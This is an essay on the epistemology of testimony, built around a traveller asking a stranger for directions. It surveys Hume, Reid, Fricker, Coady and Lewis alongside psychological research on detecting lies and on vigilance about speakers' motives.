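# Trusting the Word of an Unfamiliar Speaker

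## The question of believing a stranger

A traveller gets off a bus in a town she has never visited and asks a passer-by the way to the railway station. "Second left, past the church," he answers. She believes him and sets off. She knows nothing about his honesty, his sense of direction or his reasons for answering, and she could defend her belief with little more than "a man told me". People get many of their beliefs this way, including most of what they know about history, geography and the inside of their own bodies. The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that studies when and why such beliefs are justified.

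"Testimony" here means any case, in court or elsewhere, of a speaker telling, saying or writing that something is so, and offering it to be believed. Jonathan Adler, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), borrows an example from Kant that shows why the offer matters. A man with no plan to travel packs a suitcase in front of you so that you will conclude he is leaving. He deceives you with misleading evidence, but he has told you nothing. If he had said "I am leaving town", he would have invited you to believe him and taken on responsibility for the truth of what he said. The passer-by who tells you "second left, past the church" has done the same.

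### The isolated case

A hearer usually has more evidence than one person's word. If the traveller asks three people and all three point the same way, their agreement is itself evidence. Adler excludes such additional evidence to find out how much support one person's word gives on its own. He considers a single speaker, whom nobody corroborates, and a single sentence, which the speaker's other statements cannot support. The speaker is not an expert and is not answering as part of his job, as a clerk at an information desk would be. The conversation is an ordinary one, in which people mainly mean to inform each other and expect the truth. The hearer's belief must also continue to depend on what the speaker said. If Mary tells you that Joan is in Arkansas, and a card from Joan then arrives with an Arkansas postmark, your belief no longer depends much on Mary's word.

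Finally, the hearer has no special knowledge of the speaker, so the ideal speaker is a stranger. An unfamiliar speaker, in this sense, is someone whose language the hearer understands but whose honesty, competence and motives she knows little or nothing about.

The traveller can rarely check what a stranger tells her. She could ask a second person, but as Adler observes, the stranger would take offence if she did so in front of him, and she would be embarrassed to catch his eye.

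Real travellers never quite meet these conditions. Adler concedes that someone asking for directions will quickly notice whether the other person is a local. Gelfert argues the point much more strongly in *Beyond the ‘null setting’*, using an example from the Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady. Coady rings the telephone company about a lost bill. An anonymous voice tells him that he owes $165, due on 15 June, and he believes it without considering the speaker's reliability. Coady used the story to show that people accept what others tell them without drawing any inference about the speaker. The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker read it as showing that he was monitoring the speaker all along, since he had mentioned that the sum was within tolerable limits and that nothing in the answers sounded hesitant or suspicious. Tim Kenyon later pointed out that ringing the telephone company already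 gave Coady a lot of evidence, because he had chosen whom to call.

Gelfert concludes that readers fill in a thinly described case from their own experience and theories, so the case illustrates their disagreement but cannot settle it. The traveller's case carries the same risk, which makes it useful for posing the question but much less useful for proving any answer. A reader who pictures the man walking his dog down a quiet street has already given the traveller some evidence. If the reader instead pictures him beside a taxi rank, holding car keys, the evidence changes even though he says the same thing.

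### How the answer can be wrong

Suppose a traveller follows a stranger's directions to the station and arrives at a car park. She may have misunderstood him, because he was counting from the traffic lights and she was counting from the bus stop. He may have been mistaken, because the station moved last year and he never takes the train. Or he may have said something he did not believe, out of malice, for gain, or because he disliked admitting he did not know the way.

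The last two failures correspond to the two parts into which Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, divides a speaker's trustworthiness. On her definition, a speaker is trustworthy with respect to a particular utterance if and only if

1. the utterance is sincere, and
2. the speaker is competent on the matter, meaning that if she were sincerely to assert this, it would be so.

These, together with the fact that the speaker asserted the statement, imply that it is true. The definition concerns a single utterance, so a man who is wrong about most things can still be trustworthy about what he ate for breakfast. It also excludes liars who happen to tell the truth. If a passer-by tries to send the traveller the wrong way but is himself mistaken about the route, he may give her correct directions to the station without being trustworthy in doing so.

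A shared language can prevent misunderstanding. If both parties use "left" and "station" in the same way, and say enough to make clear where the counting starts, the traveller understands what the passer-by meant. But a shared language does not obviously prevent the other two failures. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, remarked that people sometimes mislead us "when we perfectly understand their language, by speaking lies". Some philosophers think that intelligible speech carries a presumption of truth, but that view needs a further argument.

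A norm of assertion is a rule about when it is proper to assert something. Such norms address two failures that language leaves open, insincerity and error. The rule "say only what you believe" forbids lying but permits honest error. The stricter rule "say only what you know" forbids both, and it requires a passer-by who is unsure to say so. Speakers can still break these rules. A liar breaks either one on purpose, and a man who is confidently wrong about the station breaks the stricter one without noticing. A norm can therefore rule out insincerity only as far as speakers obey it. It is even less able to rule out error, because even an obedient speaker can go only by what he thinks he knows.

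### Hume and Reid

Two terms recur throughout the debate. An entitlement is a right to believe something without needing to have, or be able to state, an argument for it. The term in this sense comes from the American philosopher Tyler Burge, who, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains, kept the word "justification" for cases in which the hearer is aware of what entitles her. A defeater is a consideration the hearer has, or should have, that removes the right to believe what was said. The traveller has a defeater if she sees a signpost to the station pointing the other way, which casts doubt on the answer itself, or if she sees the passer-by wink at a friend, which casts doubt on the speaker.

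Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that merely raise the question. If only strong evidence can defeat the right to believe a stranger, hearers may believe far more of what they are told than if any doubt can defeat it.

Reductionism is the view that a hearer must have independent reasons, from observation and past experience, to trust a speaker. It is so named because it reduces our right to believe others to our right to rely on perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionism is the view that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is a defeater. Coady introduced both labels in 1973, though the disagreement is far older. Fricker traces one form of anti-reductionism to the Nyāya school of classical Indian philosophy, which counted learning from words as a source of knowledge in its own right.

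The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses two cases to show how reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree. In the first, a friend whom you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you believe her. In the second, you hear the same news from a stranger whom you have no reason either to trust or to doubt. Everyone agrees that you are justified in believing your friend. Reductionists say that you are justified in believing the stranger only if something you know supports the stranger's reliability. Anti-reductionists say that having no reason to doubt the stranger is enough.

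The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave reductionism its classic statement in *Of Miracles* (1748). He argued that we trust what people tell us only because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. If experience had not taught us that people have tolerable memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and a sense of shame when caught in a falsehood, we would have no confidence in testimony. Our confidence should therefore rise and fall with the evidence, and Hume says it falls when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too violently. On this view, the traveller believes rightly if her experience of people and their directions supports the belief.

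Reid argued in his *Inquiry* (1764) that people trust what others say by nature, before experience gives them any reason to. He described two matching dispositions: a "principle of veracity", which inclines speakers to say what they think, and a "principle of credulity", which inclines hearers to believe them unless they have a reason not to. His main evidence was children. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, it would be weakest in infancy and grow with age, but small children believe everything and learn from experience to hold back. This is a good argument about where trust comes from, but it is less clear that it shows trust is justified. A natural disposition can still lead people astray, and someone who sides with Hume can accept the facts about children while holding that adults need better grounds for trust.

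The two camps disagree less about what the traveller should do than about what justifies it. Adler, a reductionist, still accepted the default rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer is correct to accept what a speaker asserts unless she has special reasons to object. He thought that extensive shared background evidence supported the rule. An anti-reductionist can adopt the same rule and say that the traveller needs no such evidence. Both versions depend heavily on what counts as "normal", a qualification that also applies to the trust that the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup described between strangers on a train.

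### The source problem

Hume and Reid both knew that people lie. Simion and Kelp (2020), in *How to Be an Anti-Reductionist*, use this fact to pose what they call the source problem. Speakers are free to lie, and they tend to put their own interests first, even though those interests often differ from the hearer's. One would therefore expect lying to be very common. The problem is to explain how simply taking a speaker at their word could still justify a belief.

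Believing a stranger seems less of a problem in Adler's core examples than it is, because he chose speakers with little or no motive to deceive. Suppose instead that a passer-by whose brother drives a taxi tells a traveller that the station is four miles away and there are no buses. He is as much a stranger as a passer-by with no such brother, and he speaks her language just as fluently. The only difference is his interest in her taking a taxi, which she cannot see. Philosophers have tried to justify trust in a stranger's word by appeal to the hearer's reasons about the speaker, the language they share, the norms that govern assertion, and the assurance the speaker gives.

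Simion and Kelp divide the problem in two. The subjective half is whether the hearer is being careful about what she believes or being gullible. The objective half is whether speakers are in fact reliable enough for their word to be a decent source of truth. Solving one half may not solve the other.

A careful hearer in a dishonest town watches each speaker's face, listens for hesitation and walks away from anyone who seems shifty. She is not gullible, but Simion and Kelp point to a large body of psychological research in which people do barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 answers in this town are lies, the rest are true, and she classifies lies and truths correctly 54 per cent of the time. She will believe 216 of the true answers and 276 of the lies. About 44 per cent of what she accepts is then true, against 40 per cent if she had believed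 everybody, so her care answers the subjective worry but does little to answer the objective one. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) concludes from the same field of research that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is about as reliable as trusting them blindly.

A hearer can be gullible even when the speakers around her are reliable. For example, a visitor's guidebook and sister, both usually right, might warn her that people in a town enjoy sending visitors the wrong way. The warning is false, and the locals give honest and accurate directions to anyone who asks. She ignores the warning, believes the first person she meets and catches her train. She is still gullible, because she had a good reason for doubt and ignored it. On Simion and Kelp's account, she is not entitled to her belief, even though it is true.

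The objective half is partly a question of fact, on which these writers disagree but offer little data. Reid supposed that even the greatest liars speak truth a hundred times for each lie, though he seems not to have meant the figure literally. Fricker takes it as common knowledge that false statements are quite frequent, especially on some subjects. Adler replies that such impressions exaggerate the frequency of false statements, because people remember a wrong answer but don't notice the many right ones. He may well be right about memory, which would be a reason to distrust the impression, but a better estimate would still require evidence of how often people speak falsely.

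A single figure for the reliability of testimony probably wouldn't help the traveller anyway. Fricker argues that testimony as a whole is too mixed for useful generalisations about its reliability, and that any useful ones will concern particular subjects and particular kinds of speaker. The traveller needs to know how reliable directions are when they come from people with nothing to gain by misleading her, which is a different figure from the one needed by someone asking a car dealer about a used car's mileage.

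## The view that a hearer needs reasons to trust the speaker

Reductionists argue that a hearer needs reasons to trust a stranger because she already knows that people sometimes lie and often make mistakes. If a fair number of the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, the fact that a mushroom grew there is not a good enough reason to eat it. Fricker applies the same rule to assertions. If a fair number of them are false, the fact that somebody asserted something is not a good enough reason to believe it, and the hearer needs to know something more about the speaker. Anyone who can speak a language knows how assertions come to be false, so a hearer who believes whatever she is told ignores that knowledge.

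Testimony also carries a risk of deception that perception mostly lacks, because a speaker may have an interest in what the hearer believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this argument to Paul Faulkner and also gives Christopher Green's reply that people can deceive the eye too, by planting fake objects. Green is right that this is possible, but it is rare.

A third argument, adapted from the American philosopher Laurence BonJour, tries to show that anti-reductionism is unstable. BonJour imagined a man with a reliable power of clairvoyance who has no evidence for or against having it. Everyone agrees that strong evidence against the power would make it wrong for him to rely on it, and BonJour thought that having no evidence should count against him in the same way. Anti-reductionists agree that evidence of a speaker's unreliability removes the right to believe him, so by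 the same reasoning, complete ignorance of his reliability should remove it too. Green replies with a comparison to the law of fraud. A plaintiff who ignored warning signs cannot claim that he was justified in relying on the defendant's word, but a plaintiff who merely lacked evidence of the defendant's reliability can. The comparison shows that anti-reductionism is coherent. It gives less support to the claim that anti-reductionism is correct, because courts have a reason to protect trusting people from swindlers whether or not those people believed responsibly.

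### Checking testimony in general

Global reductionism is the most ambitious form of the view that a hearer needs reasons to trust a speaker. It holds that she has one reason that covers every speaker, which is that testimony is generally reliable. On Hume's account, she learns this by noticing, over the years, that what people tell her usually matches what she finds.

Coady objected that nobody has personally checked enough reports to conclude that testimony is reliable. As Michaelian (2008) explains the objection in *Testimony as a Natural Kind*, Hume slides from what one person has observed to what people have observed collectively. Other people's checks make the evidence look enormous, but the traveller knows about them only because somebody told her, and she cannot use testimony to establish that testimony is reliable. She has verified only a minute fraction of the reports she believes,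 and that fraction does not include her own date of birth.

James Van Cleve replies that the fraction of reports checked does not matter. In the Internet Encyclopedia's account, he says that he has confirmed thousands of ordinary reports, such as that there was beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall, and that what matters is how many of the reports he checked turned out to be true. Statistically, he has a point. If the traveller had checked 300 reports drawn at random and found them all true, she could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one report in a hundred is false, whether there were thousands of reports or billions.

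But nearly all the traveller's checks are of things she could easily check, such as fridges and corridors, so they are not a random sample. Jennifer Lackey, like Fricker, thinks that testimony is too varied to support an inference from these checks to testimony in general, since people who report what happened in Greece 2,500 years ago have little in common with people who report what is in the next room. Tomoji Shogenji enlarges the sample by counting checks that nobody sets out to make. Whenever the traveller finds a shop open at the hour somebody gave her, her trust in testimony gains a little support. Counting these checks probably gives an adult good grounds for trusting people about shops and trains, but much weaker grounds for trusting them about ancient Greece, because she would seldom notice if they were wrong.

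Michaelian tries to show that checking a small sample of testimony could justify trusting the rest. A chemist who melts a few pieces of a metal learns the melting point of all of it, because the pieces share a nature. If testimony also has a stable nature, and being mostly true is part of it, a few checks might be enough. He suggests that Reid's natural disposition to speak the truth could explain this stability, with the disposition coming from natural selection rather than God. The proposal depends heavily on evolution having happened to favour honesty. Michaelian himself discusses the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who argued that selection favours animals whose signals manipulate others. His argument also concerns only reports of things people have observed, so even if it succeeds, it leaves out much of what people learn from one another.

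### Trusting this speaker on this matter

Fricker agrees that the global project is hopeless, but she also thinks it is unnecessary. The traveller could know whether most assertions are true and still not know whether the man in front of her is trustworthy about the station. Even if most are true, he might mislead her because his brother drives a taxi. The traveller needs a reason to think that this speaker is sincere and competent in saying this. Local reductionism is the view that hearers need such a reason and can often get one without assuming that the speaker is right.

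A hearer can sometimes find reason to trust a speaker by remembering how often he has been right before. Fricker prefers that the hearer consider why the speaker made the assertion. To understand an assertion at all, the hearer must already suppose that the speaker has some beliefs and aims that led him to make it, and Fricker asks her to take this explanation a little further. When a reliable friend says she has seen flying saucers, the hearer wonders whether the friend is joking, has gone mad, has been tricked or really saw them. Whether to believe the friend depends on which of these best explains why she said it.

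Fricker does not expect a traveller to vet a stranger in the street at length, since nobody has time for that. She allows the hearer two default assumptions. The hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere unless she notices signs that he is not. She may also assume that he is competent, but only on subjects about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names, where they work, what they had for breakfast and which familiar objects are in front of them. On other subjects, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

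Directions to the station fall between these groups. A local is nearly always right about them, but another visitor may well be wrong, so the traveller seems to need at least some sign that the speaker is local.

Both defaults require the hearer to monitor the speaker. Fricker means that if the speaker showed signs of dishonesty or incompetence at any point in the conversation, the hearer would notice and respond. She need not do this consciously or be able to list the signs. "I didn't like the look of him" is an acceptable report, provided she really can detect them. An anti-reductionist of the kind Fricker opposes would let the traveller believe the passer-by without this monitoring. Hearers following either policy will often believe the same people. The two sides disagree about whether a hearer is justified if she would have missed any signs of dishonesty or incompetence, but there were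 none. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson argue that an anti-reductionist can also require the hearer to be alert to such signs. If so, objections to the monitoring requirement also apply to some of Fricker's opponents.

The traveller believes that locals know their own streets and that people seldom misdirect strangers for fun, but she learned some of this from other people, which raises the worry that her reasons for trusting the man rest partly on testimony. Fricker accepts that they do. In her view, nobody can justify all of their testimony-based beliefs at once, and nobody needs to. It is enough that the traveller can support her belief in what this man says by ordinary reasoning about him, given everything else she now believes. This will disappoint readers who wanted reductionism to show that trust in testimony ultimately rests on one's own perception and memory, which Fricker does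 not claim to show.

### Young children

Young children are another problem for the view. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives the example of a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country that takes up a whole continent. The boy does not reason that his father has usually been right, and he could not have reasoned that way about the first things anybody told him. If he still knows that Australia is large, knowledge from testimony does not require reasons to trust the speaker.

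Van Cleve accepts that children go through a phase of believing nearly everything, and that on this view their beliefs in that phase are useful to them but not epistemically justified. Fricker calls the child's attitude "simple trust", in which the hearer believes what she understands and cannot yet conceive that it might be false. Fricker thinks a theory on which knowledge needs only a reliable source might count the child's beliefs as knowledge. Her own theory requires the knower to be able to defend the belief, which a child cannot do if she does not see why a speaker needs to be trustworthy.

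Lackey argues that the objection also applies to anti-reductionism. Anti-reductionists say that a belief loses its justification when the hearer has a defeater. A child too young to appreciate a reason for trusting her father is presumably too young to appreciate a reason for doubting him, so she would fail the anti-reductionist's condition as well. One answer is that such a child has no defeaters and no duty to look for them, and so meets the condition trivially. Lackey finds this implausible for a child who has heard plenty of evidence against what she believes. Goldberg answers instead that adults do the child's checking. Parents keep unreliable speakers away and correct the mistakes that get through, and on his account their vigilance is part of what makes the child's belief knowledge.

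Goldberg's answer seems roughly right about children, but it does not extend to the traveller, who has nobody to screen what the people of a strange town tell her. The example of children makes it hard to hold that all knowledge from testimony needs reasons, but it leaves open whether an adult who can look for reasons may do without them.

### Whether liars give themselves away

For adults, Fricker's demand rests partly on the factual claim that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner, "expert dissimulators amongst us being few". She concedes that honest error does not. Most people would agree with her about insincerity. Graham's *Deception detection research* describes a survey across 75 countries in which researchers asked people how they can tell when someone is lying. Nearly 64 per cent answered that liars avoid eye contact. But a 2003 research review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues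 found that the amount of eye contact has no relation to lying.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 research documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical study, about 40 judges each assessed 16 statements from 16 speakers, with a typical statement lasting under a minute. The judges had no training or lie detector and had not met the speakers before the study, so they were in much the same position as the traveller. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies. No group of judges averaged better than 73 per cent.

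Bond and DePaulo do not treat this as a complete failure, because the effect is larger than most that social psychologists study. People do pick up something, but it is very little to go on when deciding whether to believe one man about one station.

Fricker objected in 2016 that laboratory lies are unlike real ones, because a student who lies on an experimenter's instructions has no guilt to hide and nothing to lose. Graham replies that the pooled studies included police interviews with real suspects, and that accuracy was 53.3 per cent for lies the speaker had a motive to tell well and 53.4 per cent for the rest. He also describes an experiment by the communication researcher Timothy Levine that gave students a real reason to lie. Each student played a trivia game for money with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. When the person running the game was called away, leaving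 the answers in the room, the partner suggested looking at them. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it when an interviewer asked. Levine then showed recordings to 127 other students, who recognised 56 per cent of the honest denials and 53 per cent of the dishonest ones.

The judges mostly responded to a speaker's general manner. Some people come across as confident and friendly and others as tense and hesitant, and Levine found that many do so whether or not they are lying. A few people lie so badly, blushing or bursting out laughing, that everybody catches them, and they may account for some of the four points above chance. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined 153 samples, people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence, so an honest passer-by who gives muddled directions may be taken for a liar.

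### What suspicion buys

Nearly all of these studies used equal numbers of lies and truths, but ordinary conversation almost certainly contains a much higher share of truths. Graham reviews diaries and surveys in which people report one or two lies a day on average. Someone who tells two lies in a day and makes more than forty statements is honest in over 95 per cent of them. People may under-report their lies, and an average over all conversations is a poor guide to speakers with something to gain, but 95 per cent is a reasonable figure to try.

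If 950 of 1,000 statements are honest and 50 are lies, and for simplicity all the honest ones are true, a hearer who believes everything is right 950 times. A hearer who judges by demeanour, with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found, accepts 61 per cent of the honest statements (about 580) and rejects 47 per cent of the lies (about 24), so she is right roughly 603 times. Of the 606 or so statements she accepts, 95.6 per cent are true. The table repeats the calculation for the case where half of all statements are lies.

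| | 95% honest | 50% honest |
|---|---|---|
| Right, if she believes everything | 95% | 50% |
| Right, if she judges by demeanour | 60.3% | 54% |
| True statements among those she accepts | 95.6% | 53.5% |
| Lies among those she rejects | 6% | 54.7% |

On these figures, judging by demeanour is only more accurate than believing everything when fewer than about 55 per cent of statements are honest.

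Comparing 95 with 60 is a little unfair to Fricker. She asks a suspicious hearer to withhold belief, and someone who withholds belief from a true statement remains ignorant but makes no error. It is fairer to compare the statements each hearer ends up believing. Monitoring raises the share of truths among these from 95 per cent to 95.6, but the hearer who monitors also refuses to believe about 370 honest statements. A real hearer would accept many more honest statements than the judges did, because nobody has told her to expect lies. However, becoming less suspicious does not make her better at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to reject more of the truths.

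Levine calls his account truth-default theory. People presume that what they hear is honest, often without considering the question, and think about deception only when something prompts them to. In his experiments they always judge more than half of the statements to be honest. This makes them poor at spotting lies and good at recognising truths, so their overall accuracy rises with the honesty of the people around them. The habit is therefore useful where most people are honest, but a hearer would still need some way of knowing that she was in such a place.

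### What Michaelian and Graham conclude

Fricker claims that a hearer needs evidence of the speaker's trustworthiness and that monitoring the speaker usually supplies it. Michaelian accepts a version of the first claim but rejects the second. He argues that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust and no better at producing sensitive beliefs. A belief is sensitive if the hearer, using the same method, would not have held it if it had been false. Suppose the traveller watches the passer-by's face and believes him. On Bond and DePaulo's figures, she would still have believed him about 53% of the time if he had been lying, so watching him has not made her belief sensitive.

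If hearers need evidence and monitoring does not supply it, much of what people believe on others' word is unjustified. Some reductionists, in a tradition that Michaelian traces to John Locke, hold that all of it is. Michaelian does not go that far, because people do uncover lies by means other than monitoring. In a study that Graham describes, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie somebody had told them and how they found out. The most common answers were information from a third person, physical evidence, a confession or some combination of methods. Only 2 per cent said they had relied on the liar's behaviour. The students could not report lies they never discovered, and Park's team warned against treating the percentages as exact. Most of the discoveries also came a day or more after the lie, too late for a hearer who has to act soon.

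Graham uses the same research to draw a conclusion more favourable to anti-reductionism. He reconstructs Fricker's case for monitoring as a chain of claims: lying is common, liars know they are breaking a rule and so feel guilty and afraid, these feelings show, hearers can see them, and hearers who did not look would be fooled too often. He thinks that lying is too rare to justify this worry about being fooled, that most everyday liars feel little strain, and that hearers cannot reliably see what strain there is. He argues that without these claims Fricker has not shown that "someone told me so" is an inadequate reason. That seems right, but it removes only one argument for requiring reasons. The simpler point remains that a hearer who knows some speakers are untrustworthy has to consider whether this one is.

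Fricker has since conceded that whether people can monitor demeanour reliably is a question for empirical research, though she still believes they can. Graham reports that if they cannot, she is content to say that people are sometimes too credulous.

### Watching motives instead of faces

Fricker's better reply is that hearers have evidence besides demeanour. They can consider whether a statement is plausible, what the speaker's job is and whether the speaker has any reason to lie. A shop assistant, for example, has little to gain by lying about whether the shop has your shoe size. Graham accepts all of these as reasons for belief or doubt, but he objects that they are not always available and often depend on earlier testimony, so they cannot do everything Fricker wanted from monitoring.

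Psychologists call this broader caution epistemic vigilance. In a 2010 review, Dan Sperber and colleagues divided it into attention to a speaker's competence and attention to his motives. Attention to motives could in principle work far better than attention to faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 50 lies in the earlier example come from 100 speakers who visibly stand to gain from being believed. A hearer who ignores those 100 speakers and believes the other 900 will miss only 60 honest statements and accept only 10 lies, so nearly 99 per cent of what she believes will be true.

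Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how an ideal listener would take motives into account. They treat a speaker as choosing what to say according to a mixture of his own interests and the listener's:

joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

The number λ measures the speaker's benevolence. At 1 he cares only about the listener, and at 0 only about himself. The listener judges the advice by comparing how likely the speaker would have been to give it if it were good for her with how likely he would have been to give it if it were not.

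Suppose that half of all credit cards would suit the hearer. An unpaid stranger recommends 80 per cent of the cards that would suit her and 20 per cent of those that would not, so his recommendation raises the chance that a card is suitable from 50 per cent to 80. If he earns a large commission, he might recommend 90 per cent of the suitable cards and 80 per cent of the others. His recommendation then raises the chance only to about 53 per cent, because he would probably recommend the card even if it did not suit her. (The percentages are again invented.) The commission should matter less if the speaker is more benevolent.

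The 2024 paper tested this on 77 people. Oktar and colleagues followed it in 2025 with two larger experiments, reported in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. In the first, 626 Americans read about advice on a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card story, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received either no bonus or one of $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants rated how good the card was in all sixteen combinations. Larger bonuses made them trust the advice less, but less so when they thought the adviser cared about them. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across the three stories.

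A much cruder rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence, fitted the ratings from the first experiment about as well as the model did. The second experiment, with 555 people, tested a case where the rule and the model make opposite predictions. The adviser's gain was tied to the participant's, for example by splitting the bonus equally between them. The crude rule predicts that a bigger bonus will still reduce trust, while the model correctly predicts that it will increase trust. The model's correlations with the average ratings were about 0.96 in all three stories, while the crude rule's were negative. The researchers had explained the shared gain beforehand and excluded 83 people who did not understand it, so the result describes people who understood the incentives.

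Unlike the research on demeanour, these experiments give the reductionist evidence that ordinary hearers respond sensibly to a fact that bears on honesty. They do not measure how often hearers end up with true beliefs, because the advice came from imaginary people and was neither true nor false. The experimenters also told every participant exactly what the adviser stood to gain, whereas nobody tells the traveller what the passer-by stands to gain. If he wears a taxi company's jacket while telling her that the station is four miles away, she can discount what he says. But if his brother drives the taxi, she sees no motive for him to lie, and her grounds for believing him are just a general belief that people in his position seldom have a reason to lie.

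## The view that a shared language is enough

The traveller also knows that she understood the passer-by. He said "Second left, past the church" in her own language, and he used the words as she would have. Several philosophers have argued that this alone is some reason to believe what he said. If they are right, she can believe him without knowing his motives or being able to read his face.

### Interpreting an unknown language

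Coady made the best-known argument of this kind in his book *Testimony* (1992). Suppose explorers want to learn a Martian language. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument, they have to match the Martians' sounds with things nearby. If the Martians make a certain sound whenever a tree is in view, it probably means "tree". But if what the Martians said matched the facts no better than chance, they would make that sound as often in front of a lake as in front of a tree, and the explorers could learn nothing from it. Martian children could not learn the language either. Coady concludes that people who share a language must largely report the truth.

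Coady argues against Hume's appeal to experience, and Pigden sets out the reasoning in his *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*. If experience could show that testimony is reliable, it could also have shown the opposite. But explorers on Mars who found that most of the Martians' apparent reports were false would have reason to doubt that the sounds were reports at all. Coady infers that experience could have neither confirmed nor refuted the reliability of testimony.

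The argument builds on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we cannot interpret people without assuming that most of what they believe is true, an assumption called the principle of charity. Simonelli explains it with a well-known example in which a man sees a rabbit and exclaims "Gavagai!" A listener who takes the word to mean "rabbit" must also suppose that the man believes a rabbit is there. She cannot work out either what he means or what he believes without assuming something about the other, so she has to start by crediting him with the beliefs he ought to have in that situation. She must also assume that he is saying what he thinks. On Davidson's view, there could not be a community whose members were nearly always wrong or nearly always lying.

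This probably overstates how often speakers must be right for others to interpret them. Suppose a Martian market sells ten kinds of fruit, and the Martians name a fruit correctly only 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise they pick one of the other nine names at random. An explorer who holds up an apple 1,000 times will hear the word for "apple" about 200 times and each of the other words about 89 times. She can easily tell which word means "apple", although four in five of the answers are false. Chance alone would make 10 per cent of the answers true, so Martians who were right more than 10 per cent but less than 50 per cent of the time would be intelligible and mostly wrong.

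Davidson could reply that the explorer recognises the 800 false answers as false only because she already understands a great deal else, such as that the Martians are naming fruit and can see what she is holding. He would be right that nobody could interpret a speaker who was wrong about everything at once. But interpretation may depend only on truths that nobody has a reason to lie about. A car dealer might make 1,000 statements in a week, of which only ten are false, all of them about mileage. A foreigner could learn excellent English from him but still should not believe what he says about mileage.

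Coady accepts part of this point. According to Pigden, he concludes that communication requires people to agree, and to be truthful, about what is evident and observable, but not about theoretical or supernatural matters. Pigden imagines a community that habitually lies to outsiders about its religion. Anthropologists easily understand the lies, and the real beliefs once they discover them. Graham, as the Internet Encyclopedia describes his work, goes further. He imagines people who are honest and understand each other well, but whose perception or memory is so poor that most of what they believe and say about anything outside their immediate surroundings is false. Their talk about nearby things is accurate enough to give their words meanings.

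Coady's conclusion does not cover the traveller's question, even though a station is an observable thing, because she is asking about a station she cannot see from the bus stop. Interpreters learn what words mean from things that speaker and hearer can both see, but hearers mostly need testimony about things they cannot see. The traveller also learned her English somewhere else. If everybody in this town lied to visitors about the station, she would still understand every lie, because other people used the same words honestly when she was a child.

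Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, complained that Coady worries too little about whether speakers are honest and that his account would make hearers too gullible. This seems fair. Coady has a good argument that a language could not survive if everyone spoke at random, but people who lie for gain don't speak at random, since they tell the truth about nearly everything and lie when it benefits them.

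### Lewis on truthfulness and trust

The American philosopher David Lewis connected language and honesty in a different way. He asked what makes it true that the people of a town speak English rather than some other language. On his account, a language is just a pairing of sentences with meanings, and endlessly many of these pairings are used by nobody. The townspeople use English because they have a convention of being truthful and trusting in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being truthful in English means uttering a sentence only if one believes that what it means in English is so, and being trusting in English means believing what the sentences one hears mean in English.

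If Lewis is right, believing people is part of what it is to share a language with them. How much this helps the traveller depends on what he means by a convention. In his definition, a regularity in what people do or believe is a convention in a population if and only if, with few exceptions,

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone believes that the others conform;
3. this belief gives each person a good reason to conform as well;
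4. people generally prefer that everyone should conform, rather than everyone but one;
5. some other regularity could have met conditions 3 and 4 instead;
6. all of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Driving on the left is a simple example. Each British driver keeps left because the others do, nobody wants even one driver to do otherwise, and everyone keeping right would have worked just as well. With language, the alternative that condition 5 requires is truthfulness in a different language, such as Danish, rather than lying. The convention therefore explains why an honest man in this town says "left" when he means left, but does much less to explain why he is honest.

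Schwarz points out in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) required only truthfulness from speakers. Lewis added trust, the hearer's part, in the 1975 paper "Languages and Language", and Schwarz wonders whether he had a good reason to. Adding trust to the definition implies that people who share a language do believe each other, but not that they are justified in doing so. Any justification has to come from conditions 2 and 3, under which the hearer trusts speakers because she believes they are truthful. Hume could have said the same, so a reductionist can accept Lewis's whole account of language and still demand reasons for trust.

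A larger difficulty is that the convention depends on speakers and hearers wanting the same thing. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Lewis describe it as "sustained by a common interest in communication". When a helpful local talks to a traveller, both want her to reach the station. He expects her to believe him, which gives him a reason to tell the truth, as condition 3 requires. But if he wants her to take his brother's taxi, the same expectation gives him a reason to lie. He may also fail condition 4, because he might want everyone else in town to tell the truth, so that visitors stay trusting, while he alone lies.

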